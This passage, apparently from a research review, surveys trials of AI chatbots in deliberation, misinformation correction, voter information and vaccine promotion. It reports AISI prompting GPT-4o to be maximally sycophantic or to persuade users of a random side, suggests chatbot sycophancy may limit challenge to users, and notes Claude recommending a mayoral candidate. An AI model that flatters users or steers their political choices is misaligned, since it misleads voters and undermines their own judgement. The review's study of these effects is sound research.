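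Effects can match in this way and still differ greatly in size. Suppose deliberation raised support for nuclear plants by 1 point and for a wealth tax by 0.4. If conversations raised support by 0.5 and 0.2, the match would be perfect, but the effect would be half as large. Of the 12 topics, six concerned chatbots themselves, two concerned climate and energy, and none concerned vaccines.

The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls, but after the AI conversations it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the control group. Average opinion can move in the same direction as in a deliberative poll without reducing polarisation, because both parties can move by the same amount. In the 2021 climate poll, Republicans had generally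 moved further than Democrats.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, since a chatbot may challenge its user less than a person from the other party would, but they did not test this. The conversations were also far shorter than a weekend of deliberation. A participant who argues with a chatbot never has to explain her view to someone who would suffer its consequences.

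The six models moved opinion in much the same way, even though participants liked some much more than others. This is reassuring for anyone worried that one company's chatbot has an unusual influence. It also means that the influences of different chatbots may not cancel out, because they move opinion in similar directions.

Agreement with a deliberative poll is a debatable measure of whether an AI has influenced people well. Hewitt and colleagues chose this standard because people who disagree about a carbon tax can still agree that balanced discussion is a fair way to make up one's mind. But if the briefing for the original poll was slanted, a chatbot with the same slant would score well. A chatbot could also score well by making false claims that push people toward the poll's result, because the comparison uses only their opinions. A chatbot that told people about an important new study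 might move them away from the old poll's result and score badly. The researchers acknowledge several of these limits and advise companies not to train models to match the polls.

### AI that drafts a group's statement

A chatbot that briefs people gives them new facts and arguments. Other AI systems take what the members of a group already think and look for a position they share. The best-known early example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in total, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

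Each member of a small group, typically five people, writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts new versions in response to the criticisms, and the members vote again. One question takes about 15 minutes.

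The system combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which picks the statement that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, if one exists. On its own, this rule would let three members of a group of five choose a statement that the other two rank last. The round of criticism gives those two another chance to influence the text. In the experiments, the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight.

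Participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The advantage was modest, but the system took seconds rather than the minutes human mediators needed. Disagreement within groups fell after AI mediation but not after discussion without a mediator. The results also held in an online assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

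None of this ensures that a statement is true. If all five members mistakenly believe that the tetanus vaccine protects a child's classmates, a faithful statement of their common ground will include that mistake. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, say that the original design deliberately did not address the quality of information. They propose adding an AI expert that answers members' questions from a vetted set of documents. Critics could check the documents in advance, as they can with a printed briefing, but not every answer the AI would give.

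### AI in larger assemblies

A mediator has to represent people fairly, which is harder to check in larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and asked 4,500 people to judge summaries written by language models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views. This is consistent with the Habermas Machine's results, because its designers trained it to predict each member's reaction and let members object, and ordinary summarizing includes neither step.

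Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a group of 1,000 into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could compare their table's statement with their cluster's and see what had been left out. Nobody has yet shown that this works with 1,000 people, and a statement they can all accept may have little substance.

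Some critics object to the absence of human contact. In the original experiments, group members never spoke to one another. DemocracyNext argues that when a program writes the consensus, members can lose the work through which they learn to tolerate conflict and reach a shared judgement. It is more favourable to AI that points out strong objections a group has passed over, because the members still have to deal with those objections themselves.

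AI might also help the losing side accept a decision. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built an AI interviewer that asked people about their experiences, and a map on which others could hear excerpts from the interviews. In an experiment with 181 people on questions such as the minimum wage, everyone saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had explored the map trusted the process more and considered it more legitimate. Such a map might partly answer Lafont's objection, since people outside an assembly could use it too. However, people can consider a process fair even when it rests on bad information.

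Trials of AI in real assemblies have only begun. In winter 2025, organisers of a Finnish assembly on energy use tried language models for tasks such as drafting questions to experts and editing the members' arguments. University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026) describes two community panels that researchers ran in Kirklees, in northern England, in April 2026, one with an AI assistant and one without. With one panel in each condition, any difference between them could come from the assistant or from one persuasive member, and only a trial with many panels could separate the two.

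## Experiments on misinformation and correction without AI

Members of a citizens' panel have several weekends to find out which of their beliefs are wrong, but health agencies, campaigners and people who spread false claims usually get only a few seconds of someone's attention. The baseline for judging AI comes from trials, run long before chatbots, that measured how much a brief false claim changes people's minds and how much of that change a brief correction can undo.

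### How much false claims change intentions

In September 2020, three months before Britain gave its first COVID-19 vaccinations, Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues surveyed about 8,000 adults in the UK and the United States. Most participants saw five social media posts containing false or misleading claims about the vaccines, while the rest saw five accurate posts. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the false posts lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the United States, relative to the accurate ones. Posts that sounded scientific seemed to lower intentions the most.

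A 6-point fall would matter to a country trying to vaccinate nearly everyone, but participants read the posts one after another and answered minutes later, while the real decision was still months away. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the study could not reproduce a real social media platform. Seeing less misinformation may also have less effect. In three experiments reported in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022), a single piece of true or false information did not significantly change people's willingness to get vaccinated. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association,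 concludes from such experiments that the effect on intentions is small on average.

Larger doses of misinformation can change beliefs about the climate. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) showed people 20 real tweets attacking climate science or climate policy. Compared with people who saw no such tweets, they believed less strongly that climate change is real (by 0.19 SD) and that humans cause it (by 0.12 SD). Their feelings about climate action were less favorable by 0.33 SD, or about 8 points on a 100-point scale. They also did less of a tedious task that earned donations for tree planting. The study did not measure support for particular policies, so it can't show whether the tweets reduced support for a carbon tax, for example.

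Manipulative wording can make climate claims less convincing, especially true ones. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026) added techniques such as insults, loaded language and appeals to authority to true and false climate claims, and tested them on 5,121 people in five European countries. Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mainly with the true claims. Appeals to authority and false either-or choices helped false claims relative to true ones, but insults reduced agreement with both. Someone correcting a false climate claim would therefore do better to avoid insults, such as calling its supporters paid lobbyists.

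### Effect per view and number of views

These experiments measure what a claim does to people who read it, but not how many people read it. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand put the two together in a 2024 study of Facebook during the first three months of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method. In randomised experiments, they showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that many Facebook users had seen, and combined the predictions with Facebook's own data on views. The basic calculation is

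total effect per user = effect per view × views per user.

CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, reports that false claims, such as that the vaccine contained microchips, lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 percentage points in the experiments. It also reports that links flagged as misinformation by fact-checkers received 8.7 million views, or 0.037 for each of Facebook's roughly 233 million US users. Multiplying the two gives a drop of 0.056 points per user, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.05.

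Stories that cast doubt on the vaccine but that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as flagged stories did. Many came from mainstream newspapers. The most viewed was a Chicago Tribune article with a headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media never read past a headline. It received 54.9 million views, or 0.24 per user. Even if each view lowered intentions by only 0.5 points, a third of the effect of a false claim, the article would have lowered them by 0.12 points per user, about twice as much as all the flagged links together.

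The comparison between flagged and unflagged stories is more reliable than the totals. A fall of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million users is about 5.3 million people, but the researchers' exploratory estimate was that up to 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated, presumably because many people who intend to get vaccinated never do. The multiplication also assumes that scrolling past a headline has the same effect as reading it in a survey, and that a fifth alarming headline does as much harm as the first. The second assumption inflates the total for unflagged stories in particular, because people saw far more of them, but it would have to be very inaccurate to explain a 46-fold difference.

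Flagging falsehoods can do little about a headline that is literally true, and climate policy presents a similar difficulty. *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (Locatelli, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 226,775 Brazilian YouTube videos from 2019 to 2025 and found a shift from denying climate change to attacking proposed solutions, often in ways that platforms' rules do not cover. But its category of "new denial" includes any video that dismisses a solution as unworkable, so it may count defensible arguments that a particular policy will fail alongside false claims about wind power.

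### Telling people that scientists agree

A consensus message, perhaps the simplest correction for climate science, tells people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed that people who hear this first raise their estimate of how many scientists agree, then become more convinced and more worried themselves, and finally give more support to public action.

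Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested the message on 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Before reading it, participants guessed on average that about 85% of scientists agreed. The table shows the message's effects relative to a control message, and where each effect would move a person who started in the middle of the group.

| Outcome | Effect in SD | New position |
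|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68th percentile |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52nd percentile |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54th percentile |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52nd percentile |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51st percentile |

The effect is large at the first step and almost gone by the last. People learned what scientists think without changing their own opinions much, as Kahan's climate test would predict. Conservatives and people who distrust climate scientists corrected their estimates more than other people did, apparently because they had started further from 97%. The message did not backfire with either group. Telling people that 88% of the climate experts in one survey consider climate change a crisis had no additional effect.

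The samples may partly explain the weak results for policy. About two-thirds of participants had a university degree, and people who already support climate action can't increase their support much. But an earlier meta-analysis of many experiments on climate messages also found no effect on policy support. Većkalov and colleagues measured all their outcomes immediately. Other experiments have detected the improvement in people's estimates of scientific agreement days or weeks later, though that outcome is the one least directly connected to voting.

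Other climate messages have done somewhat better on policy. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* compared 11 approaches, including a consensus message, on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer in place and time raised belief the most, by 2.3 points out of 100. Having people write a letter for a child to read in the future raised support for policies such as higher carbon taxes the most, by 2.6 points. Average belief was already about 86 and policy support about 72, which limited how far either could rise, but most approaches also did little for policy support among sceptics. Frightening messages made people with low initial belief less supportive of the policies.

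None of the 11 approaches increased the time people spent on a tree-planting task like Spampatti's, and several reduced it, perhaps because the longer exercises used up participants' patience. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) reanalysed the data and found that an approach's effect on belief was almost unrelated to its effect on tree planting (a correlation of −0.03). The correlation between the effects on policy support and tree planting was −0.15. A trial that reports only a change in belief, with or without AI, is therefore weak evidence that people will act differently.

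### Fact-checks and the "backfire" effect

A fact-check responds to a particular false claim, usually after people have seen it. For years, many researchers worried that corrections could backfire. In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more likely to believe that Iraq had had them. In 2015, they reported that correcting the belief that the flu vaccine can cause flu made people who were very worried about side effects less willing to get vaccinated.

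Most later attempts to find such effects failed. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably strengthened the false belief. Haglin repeated the flu vaccine experiment in 2017 and found no backfire. Despite this evidence, Locatelli and colleagues still warn that presenting correct climate science may reinforce existing beliefs.

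Porter and Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the UK. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a 5-point scale, equivalent to about 15 points on a 100-point scale, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing the false claim without a correction raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points. By this measure, a fact-check can lower belief in a false claim far more than one exposure raises it, provided that the people who hold the false belief read the fact-check.

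The evidence on science is less consistent. *Blueprint of a smokescreen*, a paper on climate disinformation, says that corrections can improve beliefs overall but cites a contrary meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín. They found that corrections of scientific misinformation had an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. Corrections were less effective on politically divisive subjects.

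Correcting a false belief often doesn't change the related opinion. When Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected false statements by Donald Trump, his supporters' factual beliefs became more accurate but their opinion of him did not change. But in a climate experiment that Nyhan, Porter and Wood published in 2022, reading news about climate science made Americans' beliefs more accurate and increased their support for government action, even among Republicans. Both effects faded over the following weeks, and reading sceptical opinion articles weakened them, so a single correction is unlikely to outweigh a newspaper or commentator that people read every day.

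### Warning people in advance

Inoculation is meant to prepare people for false claims before they see them. Researchers warn people that someone may try to mislead them, show them a weakened example and explain what is wrong with it. The example can illustrate a particular claim, such as a petition's suggestion that scientists disagree about global warming, or a general misleading technique, such as emotional language.

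In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) measured how long the protection lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people. In one experiment, participants read a misleading petition of that kind. The average estimate of scientific agreement fell from 84% to 80% among those without preparation and rose from 85% to 92% among those who had just read an inoculation text. The difference between the groups was 0.74 SD when people saw the petition immediately after the text, 0.38 SD after 8 days and 0.28 SD after 29 days. It was 0.48 SD at the end of the month for people who reread the text on about the eighth day, but this was not a statistically significant improvement on reading it once.

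People's memory of the text was the best predictor of how well it protected them. A game in which players spread fake news themselves made people rate misleading posts as less reliable, with an immediate effect of 0.78 SD, but the researchers could no longer detect it clearly after nine days. In a 2023 reanalysis of earlier studies, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that such games mostly made people more suspicious of true and false news alike, which doesn't help voters choose between a health agency and a rumour.

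Inoculation did much worse against many false claims in a row. Spampatti and colleagues gave some participants one of six short inoculation texts before the 20 tweets, on subjects such as the scientific consensus, the trustworthiness of climate scientists and the pros and cons of climate action. In an exploratory analysis, the texts seemed to protect people's feelings about climate action against the first tweet. After all 20, there was almost no evidence that the texts protected feelings, beliefs or behaviour. The text that asked people to think about accuracy made them slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones.

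These results apply to people who have just read a text that researchers gave them. Inoculation also has its largest effects on outcomes very close to what it teaches, such as estimates of scientific agreement. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026), one such outcome was recognising alarmist posts as manipulative (0.68 SD). Neither Maertens's nor Spampatti's experiments tested whether inoculation protects support for a policy.

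### The dispute over how much misinformation matters

Researchers who consider the danger exaggerated point out that most people rarely see outright falsehoods. In a study of American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election, David Lazer and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler found that the fifth of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of visits to untrustworthy websites that year. People who seek out such material may already agree with it, in which case removing it would change few minds. Slashdot's *Facebook Studies the Spread of 'Vaccine Hesitancy'* reports that Facebook's own research found half of all vaccine-hesitant content in 10 of 638 groups of users. That finding does not show who saw the content.

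Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and others replied in 2024 that misinformation does demonstrable harm, citing examples such as the false claim that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen. The experiments partly support them, since some participants were not already convinced and false posts changed some minds. Small average effects can also matter in a close vote. A change of 0.05 percentage points, the Facebook estimate for flagged links, would be 750 people in an electorate of 1.5 million. In Oregon, 419 switched votes would have reversed the decision on GM labels.

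Part of the disagreement comes from how "misinformation" is defined. If it covers only claims that fact-checkers have flagged, the Facebook study supports the sceptics. If it includes true headlines that leave a false impression, the harm was much larger and not confined to a fringe, because a single article reached more than a fifth of Facebook's American users. But the wider definition can also include accurate reports of real side effects, and people need those reports to make up their minds.

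Another dispute is about whether misinformation causes vaccine hesitancy. A person who already distrusts the government may look for claims that vaccines are dangerous, and then appear in a survey to have been misled by misinformation. Nan (2026), in *Vaccine communication*, treats false claims, political polarisation, policy changes and distrust of institutions as related causes of hesitancy, and warns that even credible experts may have little influence on people whose views are tied to politics. People who search most for information about vaccines are often the most hesitant. This could mean that searching exposes them to falsehoods, or that worried people search more.

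Experiments with endorsements from political leaders provide the strongest evidence that elite messages matter. In a 2021 experiment by Pink and colleagues, unvaccinated Republicans who saw Trump endorse COVID-19 vaccines reported intentions to get vaccinated 5.7% higher than a control group's, a difference about as large as the drop Loomba measured. Larsen and colleagues then showed YouTube advertisements containing a Trump endorsement in about 1,000 randomly chosen US counties with low vaccination rates. They estimated that the advertisements led to about 104,000 additional vaccinations, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Unlike most trials of corrections, this experiment measured vaccinations rather than intentions.

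## Trials comparing AI chatbots with web search

Web search is a natural active control in trials of AI chatbots because someone who asks a chatbot about a carbon tax would probably otherwise have used a search engine. That person has already decided to look for information, unlike someone who comes across a social media post.

### The AI Security Institute's trials

AISI's trials are the most direct comparison on political facts. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes a first trial with 1,147 UK residents. Participants rated claims about climate change, COVID-19 policy, immigration and criminal justice from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), before and after researching two of those topics with a chatbot or a search engine. One true claim was that COVID-19 vaccines may have prevented as many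 as 15 million deaths, and one false claim was that getting the vaccine makes a person more likely to die.

The chatbot group used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model. Each participant also rated two topics they had not researched, which showed how much ratings change when people answer the same questions twice without doing research in between.

The improvement was small with either tool. Average agreement with true claims rose by 0.13 points in the chatbot group and 0.08 in the search group, while agreement with false claims fell by 0.18 and 0.10 respectively. All four changes would be between 1 and 3 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbot users averaged 17.9 minutes on their research and search users 19.8, and the researchers estimated the time saved at 6–10%. Research also moved people's opinions slightly towards progressive positions, such as giving priority to net zero, with no detectable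 difference between the tools.

Some of the claims were poorly chosen. The researchers counted it as true that renewables provide 50% of UK energy, but that figure is roughly right only for electricity, which is a fraction of the country's energy use. They counted it as false that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, although some researchers have claimed this. A participant who found accurate information on either point would have lost marks, which makes a real difference between the tools harder to detect.

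### Whether the tools are equally good

Luettgau and colleagues concluded that chatbots inform people as well as search does. They estimated a difference of 0.02 in favour of chatbots, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided beforehand to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible.

Two tools are shown to be equivalent only if the whole interval fits inside the negligible zone. Here the interval extends beyond the zone at both ends. The researchers present this as support for their conclusion, but the data are also compatible with differences they would not have called negligible. Research with either tool had an average effect of 0.26 in the same units. At the bottom of the interval, people would learn about 30% less from chatbots than from search, and at the top about two-thirds more.

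A larger trial could settle the question. Intervals narrow with the square root of the number of participants, so fitting this trial's interval inside the zone would take about five times as many people, even if the estimated difference were zero. The trial makes it unlikely that these chatbots left people much worse informed than search did, but smaller differences in either direction remain possible.

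The tools have also become more alike since the trial, which used 2024 chatbots without web search. Search engines now often show an AI summary above the links.

### Why prompts to flatter or persuade changed nothing

AISI then tested GPT-4o with two system prompts on another 1,711 people. One prompt listed the user's opinions on the topic and told the model to be as sycophantic as possible. The other told it to persuade the user of a randomly chosen side. Neither detectably changed belief in true and false claims compared with GPT-4o without special instructions (difference 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12).

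Other trials have found that chatbots can change political opinions considerably, but they measured something different. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, chatbots argued for one fixed position, such as keeping the US minimum wage below $15 an hour, and the control group saw an unrelated video or a blank page. AISI compared a persuasive chatbot with an ordinary one, and ordinary chatbots also give people information that can change their minds.

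AISI's persuasive chatbot also had to use accurate facts and logical arguments, so it had little opportunity to make anyone believe a false claim. And because it argued for each side about half the time, its effects could cancel out. If arguing for net zero raised agreement with a claim by 5 points and arguing against it lowered agreement by 5, the average effect would be zero even though both groups had changed their views.

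The effects of sycophancy could cancel out in the same way, if it pushed people with opposite views further apart. The opinions listed in the prompt were also mostly about values and policies, such as whether lockdowns went too far. A chatbot can flatter someone about lockdowns without agreeing that 5G networks spread the virus. These results are therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot could do if its instructions allowed it to lie. AISI also warns that models are becoming more persuasive.

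### Shallower knowledge from AI summaries

Explaining a subject to someone else takes more understanding than recognising a true claim about it. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people in total. Participants learned about a practical subject, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either AI summaries or web links, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used AI showed shallower knowledge. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 people who did not know where the advice came from rated the AI users' advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

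*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that the difference remained when both groups received identical facts, so worse information from the AI does not explain it. The difference also remained when everyone used Google and only some people saw its AI Overview, a summary above the search results. Adding web links to ChatGPT's answers did not remove the difference either. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* (Science News Explores) reports that about 800 people took part in the experiment with links, and only about one in four clicked one. Melumad and Yun think that people learn more when they have to find and combine sources themselves.

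The quality of the advice may reflect how hard people tried as well as how much they knew. As PsyPost points out, participants were paid the same however good their advice was, and someone with a stake in the answer might read more closely. Gardening is also a skill, whereas a voter mostly needs facts and arguments. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), an earlier study, used a topic closer to a technical policy question. It compared students using ChatGPT or Google to research nanoparticles in sunscreen and found that ChatGPT reduced both their mental effort and the depth of their research.

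A trial with a newer model found no such loss. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, had 194 people use GPT-5 mini or a search engine to research a familiar debate, such as whether to ban bottled water or require school uniforms. Participants listed arguments on both sides before and after their research. Chatbot users came up with 2.77 new arguments on average and search users with 2.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups' explanations of their own positions scored almost the same for reasoning, at 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4.

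This is only weak evidence against Melumad and Yun. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Most participants lived in South Africa, and 87% had at least a bachelor's degree. Many people already know the main arguments about school uniforms and have little to learn from either tool, so a new vaccine would be a harder test.

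The chatbot did not save time in this trial either. Its users spent about eight minutes on the task, compared with five and a half for search users. They may have found the chatbot more engaging, or had to read long answers. Downs's theory implies that voters should benefit when information takes less time and effort to get, but a chatbot seems to reduce that time and effort only for some tasks.

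### Chatbots made for voters

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, compared a chatbot with California's official voter guide before the state's November 2024 referendums. The study randomly assigned 1,463 California voters to use either the guide or BallotBot, a version of GPT-4o mini that answered from the guide's text. Each voter then took a paid quiz on one of three measures, about the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes, and could still consult the assigned source. Questions counted as in-depth if their answers came later in the guide.

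| Outcome | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions right | 82% | 81% |
| In-depth questions right | 76% | 89% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Confidence in in-depth answers (1 to 4) | 3.23 | 3.28 |
| Quiz score a week later, without the source | 66% | 66% |

The improvement on in-depth questions is large for a trial with an active control. But the last row suggests that BallotBot helped people look up answers without helping them remember more. In about a third of their messages to it, participants just pasted in a quiz question. Quick access to the right fact may be enough for a voter filling in a postal ballot at home, but it would be less useful to someone who wants to discuss the measure with a neighbour a week later.

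People who reopened BallotBot during that week scored higher on the second quiz than those who did not. People who reopened the guide wrote better explanations of how they planned to vote. This fits Melumad and Yun's findings, but both groups chose to go back, so they may already have differed from other participants.

BallotBot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted. Support for the three measures was 1, 9 and 9 percentage points higher among its users, but each comparison included fewer than 300 voters, so differences of that size could be due to chance. The trial therefore cannot rule out an effect large enough to decide a close referendum.

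Another team tested an AI guide to candidates, based on information from the election website Ballotpedia, on 2,474 voters in California and Texas. The comparison group used their preferred sources of election information. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that users of the AI guide expressed less hostility towards the other party and were more likely to say they would vote. They also chose candidates who matched their own policy views more closely. This match is a useful measure of informed voting because researchers can check it without deciding which views are right.

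European voters have long used voting-advice websites, which ask for their opinions on a list of policies and rank the parties by agreement. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, built a chatbot version with GPT-4o, and 331 Germans tried it before the 2024 European election. Users liked its simple language, and less educated people were more likely to feel informed. The study had no control group. The chatbot also took the parties' positions from GPT-4o's training instead of their manifestos, so users could have felt well informed after reading a wrong account of a party's position.

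Voters also ask ordinary chatbots how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Claude recommending Karen Bass over Nithya Raman in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. BallotBot's results are a poor guide to this use, because BallotBot took its answers from an official text that presents both sides.

### Whether confidence rises faster than knowledge

A chatbot that raised confidence faster than knowledge could leave voters worse off, since people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it. In the BallotBot trial, knowledge rose but average confidence did not. Ash and colleagues also report that BallotBot users were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer to an in-depth question. Wrong answers fell by 56% and the measure of confident mistakes by 55%, so users may simply have made fewer mistakes, and the result does not show that they became better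 at judging what they knew.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen found no difference in confidence either. Chatbot users rated their certainty about their opinions at 4.37 out of 5 and search users at 4.36, and the two groups felt they had learned about the same amount. The trials so far show little sign that chatbots raise confidence faster than knowledge, at least compared with a search engine or an official guide.

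*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) suggests that a passive reader might come away from a chatbot more confident without knowing more. In the study, which had no comparison group, 152 people in the United States and India had 397 conversations about political issues with a chatbot that acted as a tutor. When explanation made up more of the chatbot's text, users' confidence tended to rise more, and signs of reflection in their own messages accounted for only part of this. Users' engagement, measured by counting words that express reasoning, doubt and certainty, accounted for the entire link between explanation and knowledge. This result is a correlation, and people who wrote thoughtful messages may have been better learners to begin with.

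Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, asked 937 Americans to research a scientific, health or policy issue with ChatGPT. Only 19.1% used any recognised prompting technique, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, and those who did tended to be more educated. If learning from a chatbot depends on how people use it, the voters who know least may also gain least. The BallotBot trial offers some evidence against this. Among people who had seen their quiz scores, those who had known little about the measure beforehand asked for about 14% less money to answer another question if they had BallotBot instead of the guide. This suggests that they found it easier to get informed with BallotBot.

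## Trials of AI conversations about vaccines

In the trials that compared chatbots with web search, people used both tools to look things up. In most vaccine trials, researchers instead tell the chatbot to encourage vaccination, as a health campaign would, and then ask people whether they intend to get vaccinated. A few trials also check whether people actually get vaccinated.

Several of the main trials concern the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes almost all cervical cancer. The vaccine works best when given before children become sexually active, so parents usually decide. This research is recent. *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, a 2023 review, found six vaccine chatbots, only one of which could compose its own replies.

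### More appointments in China

In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 classes in ten schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province to one of two groups. In half the classes, parents could use a chatbot for two weeks. In the other half, parents got usual care, which was whatever local promotion of the vaccine was already under way. The analysis included 2,671 parents of girls mostly aged 12 to 15. The chatbot combined GPT-4 with a database of information from Chinese health authorities on side effects, myths, prices and where to book.

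| Outcome | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated, from official records | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Appointment booked, as parents reported | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Parent consulted a health professional | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate, before and after | 74.3%, 70.9% | 72.1%, 68.1% |
| Knowledge of HPV out of 10, before and after | 6.3, 7.1 | 6.1, 6.2 |

The first two rows add up to the main result, 7.1% in the chatbot group against 1.8% in the other. Most of that difference comes from appointments that the researchers could not verify, because China has no unified booking system. Official records show 17 vaccinated girls in the chatbot group and one in the other. This difference in recorded vaccinations is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to one extra vaccination for about every 80 parents.

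Parents' willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and the chatbot had no detectable effect on it or on confidence in the vaccine. The chatbot seems to have prompted action from parents who were already willing to vaccinate. The reminders may explain part of this effect, since coordinators sent the chatbot group a link every four days and sent the other parents nothing. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the messages alone could have increased interest.

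A much larger trial in Argentina shows that reminders and practical help can raise vaccination rates without a language model. Brown, Barrera and colleagues (2024), in *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, studied 249,705 people who had already had at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Their menu-based WhatsApp chatbot told people whether they were eligible for another dose, found the nearest centre, asked them to choose a date and reminded them the day before. Among people who received no message, 0.70% got their next dose within four weeks, according to government records. A single reminder raised that by 0.57 percentage points and the chatbot by 1.56, slightly more than the rise in recorded vaccinations in China.

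Practical help can also raise vaccination when the comparison group uses a chatbot too. In *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) assigned 374 Hong Kong residents aged 65 or over to one of two chatbots. One chose videos based on each person's readiness to get vaccinated, gave details of nearby hospitals to those who were ready, and answered questions by matching keywords to prepared answers. The other sent a standard video with the same information as the government's campaign. About a year after the programme ended, 29.4% of the first group and 18.7% of the second had received the free vaccine, as confirmed by receipts they sent in. The margin of error for this 10.7-point difference is wide, from 2 to 19 points.

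### AI conversations and official leaflets

None of these results shows whether a conversation with a language model changes parents' minds more than a good leaflet does. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2026) on 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK whose children had not had the HPV vaccine, as far as the parents knew. Most were reluctant. Before the trial, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026).

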